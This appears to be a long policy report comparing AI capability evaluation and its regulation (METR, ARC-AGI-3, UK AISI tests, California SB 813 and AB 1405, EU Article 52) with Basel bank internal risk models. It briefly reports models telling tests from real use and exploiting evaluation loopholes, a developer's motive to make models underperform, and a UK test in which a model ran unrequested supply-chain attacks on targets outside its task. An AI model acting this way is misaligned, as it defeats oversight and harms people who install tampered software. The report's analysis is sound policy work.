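METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the scores of recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its score would fall to 256 minutes. A legal threshold of 300 minutes would have covered the model in January but not in March, even though the model hadn't changed.

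METR also considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least" that level by spring 2026. Time horizons are more closely related to harm than a general index is, because a long hacking operation requires persistence, but a long horizon on harmless programming tasks is only indirect evidence of danger. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs their cooperation to test models before release.

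#### One model, two scores

A model's test score depends partly on the harness, the software that presents the tasks and manages the model's memory. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

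The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models because the standard harness is the same for everyone. A safety regulator would have more reason to use 99.9%, since people who misuse a model will use whatever tools make it work best. A rule that set a line at 80% without specifying the harness would let the developer choose its tier. Basel's rule for two ratings, which is to use the less favorable one, suggests using the higher score here.

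#### Errors in the tests

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Astra then scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, which leaves almost no room to distinguish it from a better model.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, has errors that push scores in both directions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a perfect programmer might score no more than about 84%. But OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. OpenAI is a developer with an interest in which benchmarks stay in use, although Epoch AI also rated this one "Flawed" in September.

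Rating agencies made comparable mistakes in their models. But supervisors could eventually notice when a grade had too many defaults, whereas an error in a benchmark stays hidden until somebody examines the test problems.

#### Government tests

Government institutes can test for dangerous abilities directly. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra carried out an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. The attack tampered with software that others would install, so this result is more closely linked to harm than any general index.

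Taxpayers fund the institute, which removes the conflict of interest over fees. It still depends on developers for early access, and the British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country. Its tests don't produce a single number with a fixed meaning, so a regulator couldn't assign a tier directly from the results.

#### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

The EU has the clearest legal route to a capability score, because the European Commission can add benchmarks to its criteria for systemic risk. In October 2025 the Commission published six studies by outside experts, including *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*. The experts worked closely with the AI Office, and companies didn't commission the work. The studies are scientific advice, though, and don't create a legal score. The Commission's research center also had the experts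 study safety benchmarks and a model's reach separately.

Scores are also harder to keep stable under the AI Act. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a fixed score, like a fixed compute threshold, would match that definition less well as those models improve.

| Candidate | Independence | Stability | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Sells no ratings, but a developer paid for one of its benchmarks | Small revisions; depends on sound benchmarks | Weak |
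| METR's time horizon | Takes no fees, but needs developers' cooperation | Revisions of up to 20%; unreliable above 16 hours | Indirect, through autonomy |
| Government tests | Public money, but needs developers' cooperation | No common scale | Close, though in simulation |
| Joint Research Centre's proposal | Outside experts advising the regulator | No record of use in law | Addresses capability, not harm itself |

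### No defaults to check against

AI evaluators can't expect to build a record like the rating agencies' default rates within a few years. Suppose 24 models are in use, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 0.99^72, or about 49%. If the yearly risk were only 0.1%, the chance would be 93%. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which figure was right, and it would be unacceptable to wait for a catastrophe to find out.

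In this respect, AI models resemble CDOs more than ordinary companies. CDOs were new and complicated, had almost no record of losses, and came mostly from a few large firms, and ratings did worst under those conditions.

Regulators could check capability scores against less severe incidents. Once the state laws have produced several years of incident reports, an evaluator could see whether models with higher hacking scores were involved in more attacks. This would test the scores only for the kinds of harm that happen regularly. It also wouldn't separate a model's ability from its popularity, since a widely used model will appear in more incidents.

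Developers also have different motives from bond issuers. A high credit rating pleases both investors and regulators, so an issuer always wants the highest rating. An AI developer wants high scores to attract customers but may want low ones to avoid regulatory obligations. OpenAI advertises that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and it would lose sales if it made the model underperform on public tests.

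Customers also read general benchmark scores, so developers have a reason to score well on them, which gives regulators some protection against artificially low results. Regulators have less protection on tests of biological weapons knowledge, where a high score attracts few customers. The scores that are hardest to push down are therefore the least closely tied to harm. Bond issuers can shop for the agency that will rate them highest, whereas a developer seeking a low score would choose the evaluator who is worst at drawing out a model's abilities.

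Capability scores can also mislead when the developer has done nothing to distort them. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Credit ratings don't have this problem, because even though a company can hide bad loans, the loans don't behave differently when an analyst examines them.

### California's rules for evaluators

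California has begun to regulate evaluators. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The law covers the recognition of evaluators, as Basel's eligibility criteria do for rating agencies. AB 1405, a companion bill that became law the same day, sets rules for evaluators' professional conduct.

Under the bill text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an organization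 at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

That ban prevents the most direct way of buying a favorable result, but rating agencies rarely needed such a contract to favor issuers. The agencies earned their fees from issuers who could take the next deal to a competitor, and SB 813 leaves developers just as free to switch organizations. Each organization also proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and SB 813 has nothing like Basel's mapping to make their conclusions comparable.

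The pressure on evaluators should nevertheless be limited, because the law gives a favorable assessment little legal value. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary, and the law's text does not require any developer to use it. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

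Earlier versions of the bill gave certified developers much more legal protection. One made certification a defense against claims for injury or property damage. In the next, certification created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the model of Opp, Opp and Harris, either version would have raised r, the value of a label apart from the information it provides. The legislature removed most of that value, but this also gives developers less reason to seek an assessment.

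AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a public register may carry out such audits from January 1, 2029. The main rules are:

- An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as one.
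- It may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the company.
- It may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on it.
- The report must describe the limits of the audit, including gaps in the auditor's access.

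An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final text lets them accept a job there as soon as their work on the audit ends, which weakens the rule considerably. Auditors who violate the rules can be removed from the register after notice and a chance to correct or contest the violations. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

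The ban on auditing one's own work would have been useful for CDOs, because rating agencies discussed the design of these products with the banks and then rated them. But AB 1405 covers internal controls, not model capabilities, so an evaluator who produces only a capability score may fall outside it. Neither law requires a developer to disclose that it consulted several evaluators or dropped one before that evaluator finished its report, so a developer could still ask three evaluators for a preliminary view and publish only the assessment it liked best.

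## How banks win permission to use their own models and what they save

Banks with permission to use the internal-ratings-based (IRB) approach rely on their own risk estimates instead of outside ratings. This can cut the capital required for a safe loan by more than two-thirds. Banks therefore have a strong reason to seek permission and, once they have it, to make their loans look safe. Their record is some of the best evidence of what happens when a firm's own risk estimates replace a regulator's default.

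### The inputs and the formula

The calculation uses four numbers for each loan:

- **Probability of default (PD):** the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.
- **Loss given default (LGD):** the share of the exposure that the bank would lose, after selling any collateral.
- **Exposure at default (EAD):** the amount the borrower would owe at that point, including credit lines it would probably have drawn by then.
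- **Effective maturity (M):** roughly, how many years the loan still has to run.

In the foundation version of the approach, a bank lending to companies estimates only the PD and uses standard values for the rest. In the advanced version, it estimates all four.

The bank then has to put these numbers into a formula that it can't change. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the version for companies:

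K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × m

risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD

K is the required capital as a share of the exposure. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. The 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%, so 8% of the risk-weighted assets equals the required capital.

The formula assumes that a company defaults when its assets become worth less than it owes. Their value depends partly on the economy and partly on the company's own luck. In a large portfolio of small loans the luck averages out, so the formula only has to ask how many borrowers would default if the economy did very badly. Each part contributes to the answer:

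- G(PD) converts the PD into a threshold, meaning how bad a year the company must have before it defaults.
- G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse.
- R is the asset correlation, which measures how closely the company's fortunes follow the economy.
- N converts the result back into a probability of default, now for the very bad year.
- PD × LGD is the expected loss in a normal year. The formula subtracts it because banks should cover it through loan pricing and provisions (money set aside for bad loans).
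- m is the maturity adjustment, which raises the requirement for longer loans because the borrower has more time to deteriorate.

The Committee also fixed R and m. Leaving out a term too small to matter, they are:

R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

m = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

R is close to 24% for the safest companies and falls toward 12% for the riskiest, because weak companies more often fail for reasons specific to them. Companies with annual sales below €50 million get a lower R, and therefore a lower weight.

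The Basel Committee chose the one-in-a-thousand standard partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. That margin helps with random errors but does much less if banks consistently err in the same direction. The formula also gives a loan the same capital requirement whatever else the bank holds, which assumes that every bank is well diversified. Supervisors have to deal separately with a bank that has lent too much to one industry.

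### A loan of €100 million

Suppose the bank estimates a PD of 0.1% for the earlier €100 million loan to a large unrated company. The LGD is 45% and the maturity 2.5 years, both standard values under Basel II's foundation version.

1. R is 23.4%, and the probability of default rises from 0.1% in a normal year to 3.4% in the very bad one.
2. At an LGD of 45%, the loss in that year is €1.54 million.
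3. Subtracting the expected loss of €45,000 leaves €1.49 million.
4. The maturity adjustment multiplies this by 1.59, which gives required capital of €2.37 million.

The risk weight is therefore 29.65%, the same as in the Basel II annex reproduced in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). Under the default weight of 100%, the loan requires €8 million of capital, so the bank saves about €5.6 million, or 70%.

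The saving depends heavily on the PD. These are the annex's weights for other companies with the same LGD and maturity:

| PD | Risk weight | Capital for €100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 14.44% | €1.16m |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €2.37m |
| 0.25% | 49.47% | €3.96m |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.57m |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.39m |
| 2.00% | 114.86% | €9.19m |
| 5.00% | 149.86% | €11.99m |
| 10.00% | 193.09% | €15.45m |

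A bank lowers its capital requirement by using its own model for an unrated company only if it estimates the company's probability of default at below about 1.3%. Above that, the model requires more capital than the standardized approach does.

The weights also rise fastest at the lowest PDs. Lowering an estimate from 0.25% to 0.10% saves €1.59 million on this loan, while lowering one from 1.50% to 1.30%, a larger change in percentage points, saves only €0.37 million. Small errors therefore matter most in the estimates for very safe companies, where they are also hardest to detect because such companies rarely default. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/48/EC* (2006) limited the problem by setting a minimum PD of 0.03% for companies. The Basel Committee has since raised its own minimum to 0.05%.

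### Getting permission

Germany introduced the IRB approach in 2007. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, describe how a bank there obtained approval:

1. The bank gave the supervisor a plan that divided its loans into portfolios and said when each would move to the new approach. The whole process could take no more than five years.
2. For each portfolio, the bank had to show that it had already used the model in its own business for at least three years. It also needed enough data on how past loans had performed.
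3. The supervisor examined the model and approved it, or held the portfolio back until the model or the data improved.
4. After approval, every existing and new loan in the portfolio moved permanently. The bank had to validate the model each year and adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults.

Loan officers could override the model's estimate for a particular borrower, but the supervisor might demand a new model if they did so too often.

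A bank must already be using a model before regulators will approve it. A bank that sets prices and approves loans with a model loses money if the model is wrong, which gives it a reason for accuracy that it would lack if it built the model only for the regulator. But after approval, a low risk estimate also reduces the capital the bank must hold.

All this is expensive. Many banks run more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied applied to use their own models, but those 45 were among the largest and accounted for about half of the loans.

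Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, report that American regulators required the largest banks, those with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, to use the advanced version. These banks first completed a "parallel run", calculating the modelled figures while the old rules still determined their capital. A parallel run lets the supervisor observe a model before the bank can benefit from it, but the bank may already choose its estimates with that later benefit in mind.

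### Why banks can't pick which loans to model

A bank that could choose the approach loan by loan would use its own models for safe loans and the standardized approach for risky ones. Suppose it lends €100 million to each of two unrated companies, one with a 0.1% probability of default and the other with a 5% probability.

| | PD of 0.1% | PD of 5% | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for both | €8.0m | €8.0m | €16.0m |
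| Model for both | €2.4m | €12.0m | €14.4m |
| Model for the safe loan only | €2.4m | €8.0m | €10.4m |

If the bank's estimates are right, modelling both loans reduces the total by 10% and moves capital to the riskier loan. Modelling only the safe loan reduces the total by 35%, even though the bank made its estimates honestly.

Basel II therefore expected a bank that adopted the approach to extend it to all its significant portfolios. German banks had some choice over the order, with the supervisor's approval, but had to finish within the five years. Banks could leave out business lines they were winding down, and could keep loans to governments on the standardized approach permanently. The exception for government loans is generous, because the default weight for a government's own-currency debt is often zero and almost any realistic estimate would be higher.

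The 2017 revision relaxed the rule. A bank that models some of its loans in an asset class, such as mortgages, must still extend the models to the rest of that class, but it can leave other classes on the default. This lets a bank avoid building models for classes where it has little data. It also restores some of the bank's freedom to model only where doing so saves it money.

Some loans, such as project finance, have a third route. Project finance is repaid from the income of something like a power plant or a toll road, and a bank that can't estimate PDs uses its judgment to grade each project as strong, good, satisfactory or weak. The regulator describes these grades and sets their weights, as the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* and the Basel II annexes explain. The regulator also controls some inputs in the other routes. According to the BIS, even a bank with full approval may have to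 use a supervisory value instead of its own estimate.

### How much banks saved

The Basel Committee wanted the IRB approach to keep total capital requirements about the same while still giving banks "incentives to adopt" the advanced approaches. The Basel II text therefore provided for a scaling factor, which the Committee set at 1.06. This added 6% to modelled risk-weighted assets for credit. In the example above, it would raise the weight from 29.65% to 31.4%.

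In 2006, before most countries had introduced the rules, the Committee's fifth impact study estimated how they would change required capital compared with Basel I. At large international banks in the Group of Ten, required capital would rise by 1.7% under the standardized approach and fall by 7.1% under the advanced version. At smaller banks in the same countries, it would fall by 1.3% under the standardized approach and by 26.7% under the advanced version, mainly because they held more mortgages and other loans to individuals. Smaller banks therefore had more to gain from the models in percentage terms, but they were often the least able to afford them.

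Basel II's standardized weight for an ordinary home loan was 35%. With an LGD of 25%, the annex gives a modelled weight of 11.83% for borrowers with a PD of 0.25%, and 5.94% for those with a PD of 0.1%. For €100 million of loans to the latter group, a small bank using the standardized weight needed €2.8 million of capital, while a large bank with a model needed €0.48 million. The small bank needed almost six times as much capital for identical loans, which put it at a disadvantage in lending to safe borrowers. The 2017 rules reduce the gap by lowering the standardized weight to 20% for home loans of up to half the property's value.

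The average saving on German company loans was much larger than the regulator had planned. Behn and colleagues looked at loans that banks with IRB permission had not yet moved to that approach. Their average risk weight under the default was 61.6%, after allowing for collateral. Using the banks' own estimates in the formula would have lowered it to 59.0%, a saving of 2.6 percentage points. Yet the loans that had already moved had an average weight of only 49.0%. Either these loans were safer or the banks' estimates for them were too low.

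### The evidence from Germany

To separate these explanations, Behn and colleagues used 2008 to 2012 data from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Because approval came in stages, the same bank's PD estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others, and it had to report estimates for both.

Banks reported an average probability of default of 1.8% for loans that had moved to their own models, compared with 2.6% for loans still under the standardized approach. But the loans that had moved were no safer. Between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% of the others.

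Behn and colleagues then compared estimates for the same company in the same year. A company that stops paying one bank normally counts as in default with all of them, so every bank should estimate about the same probability of default (PD). But banks reported PDs that were 22% to 29% lower when the estimate affected how much capital they had to hold. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting this would raise required capital from 5.19% of an unsecured loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

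The shortfall was worst among the loans that banks reported as safest. The table compares the capital that reported PDs implied with what actual default rates would have implied.

| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported PD | Capital per €100, from reported PDs | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
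| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Across all four bands, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the existing requirement for the unsecured part of these loans. About €24.4 billion of that was in the safest band.

These figures probably exaggerate how far the bias was concentrated in the safest band. Even if every bank is honest, sorting loans by reported PD puts estimates that are too low in the bottom band and estimates that are too high in the top one. But honest errors alone would have made actual default rates in the top band lower than the reported PDs, and they were higher.

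The 2009 recession can't easily explain the gap either, because the same banks' estimates for loans still under the standardized approach roughly matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards.

The banks' models for the loans that had moved were better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that wouldn't, but their estimates of default risk were too low. A supervisor who tests only whether a model ranks borrowers correctly would miss that the estimates are too low.

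How the bias arose is less clear. Banks didn't cut their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved, which supervisors would have noticed. The bias was larger in new loans. Under the new approach, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and by about 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loans still under the default approach showed no such difference. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavorable impressions of a company, such as doubts about its managers, which would have made the inputs more favorable without changing the approved model. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

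A more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. If several banks compete for a customer, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan. Only the winner's risk estimate then enters the register, so the average looks too low even though nobody intended it. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but doubt it fully explains the low estimates, because banks charged higher interest on the loans that had moved, even compared with other loans to the same company in the same year. This suggests the banks knew about the risk. The interest-rate evidence is weaker than the rest, though, because the register doesn't record interest rates and the researchers had to infer them from repayments and company accounts for a much smaller sample.

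The pattern across banks also points to incentives. For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital and banks that relied more on interest income reported lower PDs. This doesn't prove that anyone knowingly reported a false number, and Behn and colleagues don't claim it does. But overly optimistic PDs reduce a bank's ability to absorb losses whether or not the optimism is deliberate.

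### Evidence from other countries

The German study covers one country, but *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) found something similar in 21 OECD countries. It compared the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets at 115 banks before and after they received IRB approval between 2007 and 2010. Approval lowered this ratio by 0.029, which raised an average bank's reported capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without any new capital.

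A bank's ratio could fall without manipulation, because the bank moved into safer assets or because its models measured risk more accurately than the old classes. Mariathasan and Merrouche had no data on individual loans, so they could only control for the broad types of assets each bank held. Their evidence for manipulation is that the ratio fell more at banks with little capital, in countries with weak legal frameworks for supervision, and where a supervisor had many IRB banks to oversee. Manipulation would produce this pattern, which better measurement would not obviously explain.

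Reported risk before bank failures provides a further check. It rose, as expected, at banks that had not adopted the IRB approach. It did not rise at banks that had adopted it, and it fell at adopters that also had little capital. Failures are rare and these happened during a financial crisis, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, but it is worrying because supervisors are supposed to be able to use reported risk as a warning.

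Plosser and Santos compared the probabilities of default (PDs) that US banks reported for the same syndicated loans, in which several banks each lend part of the money to one borrower. Regulators collected the PDs from 15 large banks on 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013. Some banks consistently reported PDs below the median of the banks sharing the loan, and these tended to be the banks with less capital. The gap in PDs between a bank with little capital and one with plenty was as large as 1 percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third.

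Plosser and Santos tested whether some banks hold little capital and report low PDs simply because their managers are less cautious. They followed each bank over time, which removes any lasting difference in attitude, and the link between low capital and low PDs remained. It was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less, and for loans that made up more of the bank's portfolio. The PDs from banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, although a merely optimistic bank should still price its loans according to its own estimates.

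Unlike the German study, this one measures each bank against the others rather than against actual defaults, so it would detect nothing if all the banks understated risk equally. Some of the banks were still in their parallel run, and US rules from 2011 stopped a bank's models from reducing its total requirement below the generally applicable one. American banks therefore had less to gain from low estimates than German banks did.

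The studies also disagree about where the bias should be largest. Behn and colleagues argue that banks gain most from understating the PDs of safe companies, where the weights rise steeply, and they find the largest bias there. Plosser and Santos argue that a bank must change the PD of a risky company by more to get the same saving, and they find a larger bias among risky borrowers. Both arguments start from the same curve, and each study's data fit its own prediction. Part of the difference may come from whether the bias is measured in proportion to the PD or in percentage points. Still, if the curve can predict either pattern, the pattern alone is weak evidence that banks understate PDs on purpose.

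Some disagreement between banks is also legitimate. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes differences in banks' estimated probabilities of default for the same American loan partly to the banks' incentives and partly to their models and private information about the borrower. A supervisor who required every bank to report the same figure would lose that private information, which is much of the reason for using internal models.

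All three main studies found that banks with less capital reported less risk, despite their different data and methods. This makes it hard to believe that the savings only reflected lower risk. The size of the unjustified savings is far less certain, since the €34.7 billion estimate covers only company loans in one country during unusual years.

Supervisors had approved all of the German models. They could easily miss the bias because they examined one model at a time, with few defaults to go by. If defaults are independent, a portfolio of 500 companies with a reported PD of 0.1% has a 61% chance of seeing none in a year when the estimate is right, and a 37% chance when the true PD is twice as high. Behn and colleagues could see the bias because they had almost 238,000 observations of modelled loans from 45 banks. Plosser and Santos add that American rules specified no penalty for a model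 that performed badly, so a bank risked little by being optimistic.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee's main response was the output floor, set at 72.5% of the standardized total. (A separate leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, also limits how little capital a bank can hold.)

The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each loan. Suppose a bank has €1 billion of loans and its models give the same weights as the Basel II annex.

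| Loans | Standardized weight | Standardized assets | Modelled weight | Modelled assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €400m of home loans, PD 0.25% | 30% | €120m | 11.83% | €47m |
| €300m to unrated companies, PD 0.1% | 100% | €300m | 29.65% | €89m |
| €300m to unrated companies, PD 2% | 100% | €300m | 114.86% | €345m |
| **Total risk-weighted assets** | | **€720m** | | **€481m** |

The floor is 72.5% of €720 million, or €522 million. This is more than the modelled total, so the bank must use €522 million and hold €41.8 million of capital instead of €38.5 million. The safer companies' modelled weight of 29.65% is far below 72.5% of their default weight, but the bank can keep using it because the high weight on the riskier companies partly offsets it. A floor on each type of loan would have raised the total to €649 million and the capital to €51.9 million.

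Critics object that the floor penalizes banks with safe loans. A bank that lent the whole €1 billion to the companies with a PD of 0.1% would need €58 million of capital under the floor, compared with €23.7 million under its model. If it lent everything to the companies with a PD of 2%, the model would already require €91.9 million and the floor would have no effect. The floor also brings back some of the arbitrage of Basel I, because the safe bank could replace all its customers with companies that have a PD of 0.5%, five times as high, and still need €58 million.

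This objection is correct if the bank's estimates are right, but the German data suggest that they often weren't for this kind of loan. In the band that banks reported as safest, they held €1.9 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending, while actual defaults implied that they needed €6.1. Applied to a portfolio of such loans, the floor would have required €5.8, because nearly all the borrowers were unrated companies with a default weight of 100%. That would have been about right on average. But because the supervisor can't tell a bank whose loans really are safe from one whose models are too optimistic, the floor treats them the same way, and the safer bank has to hold more capital than its loans warrant.

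### The retreat from internal models

The 2017 revision also barred banks from using the advanced version for loans to other banks or to companies with annual revenue above €500 million, because these borrowers default too rarely for banks to estimate losses reliably. Banks may still estimate these borrowers' PDs, but they may no longer use the IRB approach for shares at all.

The European Union began phasing in the output floor in January 2025. It started at 50%, stands at 55% in 2026, and will reach 72.5% in 2030. The floor wouldn't affect the bank in the example until 2029, when it reaches 70%, or €504 million.

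An EU concession postpones the effect further. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may weight unrated companies at 65% instead of 100% if it estimates their PD at no more than 0.5%. This would lower the example's standardized total from €720 million to €615 million and the full floor to €446 million, below the modelled €481 million. The concession addresses the complaint about safe portfolios, and few European companies have ratings. But it makes the floor depend on the bank's own PD estimates, which the floor is meant to guard against.

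The United Kingdom is due to apply its version of the rules from January 1, 2027, with the full floor in 2030.

American regulators proposed going further in 2023 by removing internal credit models from the capital rules altogether. Banks strongly opposed the proposal, mostly because it would have raised their total requirements, and regulators never adopted it. A new proposal in March 2026 would again restrict credit models. This would cost large American banks less than it would cost European ones, because American banks must already meet the full standardized requirement as well as the modelled one. Their models can raise the capital they need but can't lower it below the standardized figure.

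Some banks are giving up models voluntarily. ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, has moved some of its loan portfolios to simpler approaches. Once the full floor applies, a bank can save at most 27.5% of its standardized requirement, and it still has to pay to build, validate and defend its models.

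## How a developer could leave the default

A developer above the EU's compute threshold starts on the default, whereas a bank falls back on the standardized approach when it gives up its internal models. The developer can leave the default only by persuading the European Commission that its model doesn't belong there. The AI Act has a procedure for this, but no developer appears to have used it publicly.

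### Contesting the presumption in the EU

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, for a model that it doesn't expect to be among the best. Article 52, as the European Commission publishes it, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 provide the following route:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross the threshold, normally before training starts.
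2. With the notification, it may submit arguments that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission assesses the arguments. If it intends to reject them, it first sends the developer a draft decision, and the developer can respond and inspect the file.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons.

According to the European Commission, the developer bears the burden of proof, so inconclusive evidence leaves the model in the systemic-risk class. The standard of proof is less clear. Article 52 requires the developer to "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk, whereas under the guidelines the Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Strong evidence that a model is far from the frontier might pass the second test but not the first.

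The developer's evidence should include benchmark results or, if the model doesn't exist yet, forecasts of them. A forecast can come from a scaling analysis, which extends the trend from smaller models. For example, if the developer's earlier models at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP scored 100, 108 and 116 on Epoch AI's index, scores rose eight points for each tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, a new model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP should score about 126, far below GPT-6 Astra's 167. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's design, training data, training methods and expected use of tools. It takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 10^26 FLOP would need a stronger case than one at 2 × 10^25.

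A score of 126 is close to that of GPT-4, which was at the frontier in 2023. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and says this level isn't fixed. A model that would have failed the comparison in 2023 might therefore pass it now, although it could do just as much harm.

A developer can't leave the class by pointing to safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because the Commission considers the risk still present and in need of continuous management. Bank rules are more generous, since collateral reduces the capital required for a loan. But a filter can fail when somebody finds the right wording, which isn't a risk with collateral such as a house.

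Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the developer's duties, so a developer can't gain time by submitting weak ones, but good arguments also become less useful. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying, and must complete a full risk assessment before release. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines' account of the procedure sets a deadline for the Commission's decision, so an acceptance could arrive after the developer had done most of the work it hoped to avoid. This helps explain why the Code's chairs asked for a rapid procedure.

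If the Commission accepts the arguments, the systemic-risk duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it provided was seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse the decision, and it can also designate the model later on other grounds. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties continue.

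A developer can ask for a reassessment only if the Commission itself designated the model. It must wait six months after the designation and give reasons that have arisen since then. If the request is refused, it can try again six months later. Article 52 gives no such right to a developer whose arguments failed at notification, even if the finished model turns out much weaker than forecast. This gap is odd because the best evidence about a model exists only after training.

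### Why nobody seems to have tried

No attempt to rebut the presumption appears to have become public by early October 2026, though there may have been confidential ones. The European Commission doesn't have to publish the arguments it receives, so a model that left the class would just be missing from the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it, which suggests they have chosen to comply.

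The leading companies have little to gain from telling a regulator that their models aren't among the most advanced. Older or less capable models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, are better candidates for leaving the default. But Meta has no need to hurry, because developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Waiting would also help Meta's case, because an old model falls further behind the frontier every month.

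Developers may also hope for a higher threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The same note lists the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority. Without clearer criteria, a developer can't tell what benchmark score would be low enough to leave the default.

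The pressure to comply is also recent. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that in August 2026 developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties. Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether they meet the criteria.

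### Lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code of Practice offers narrower relief, which a developer can claim without prior approval. Under the safety chapter published by the European Commission, the developer compares its new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office.
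- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters.
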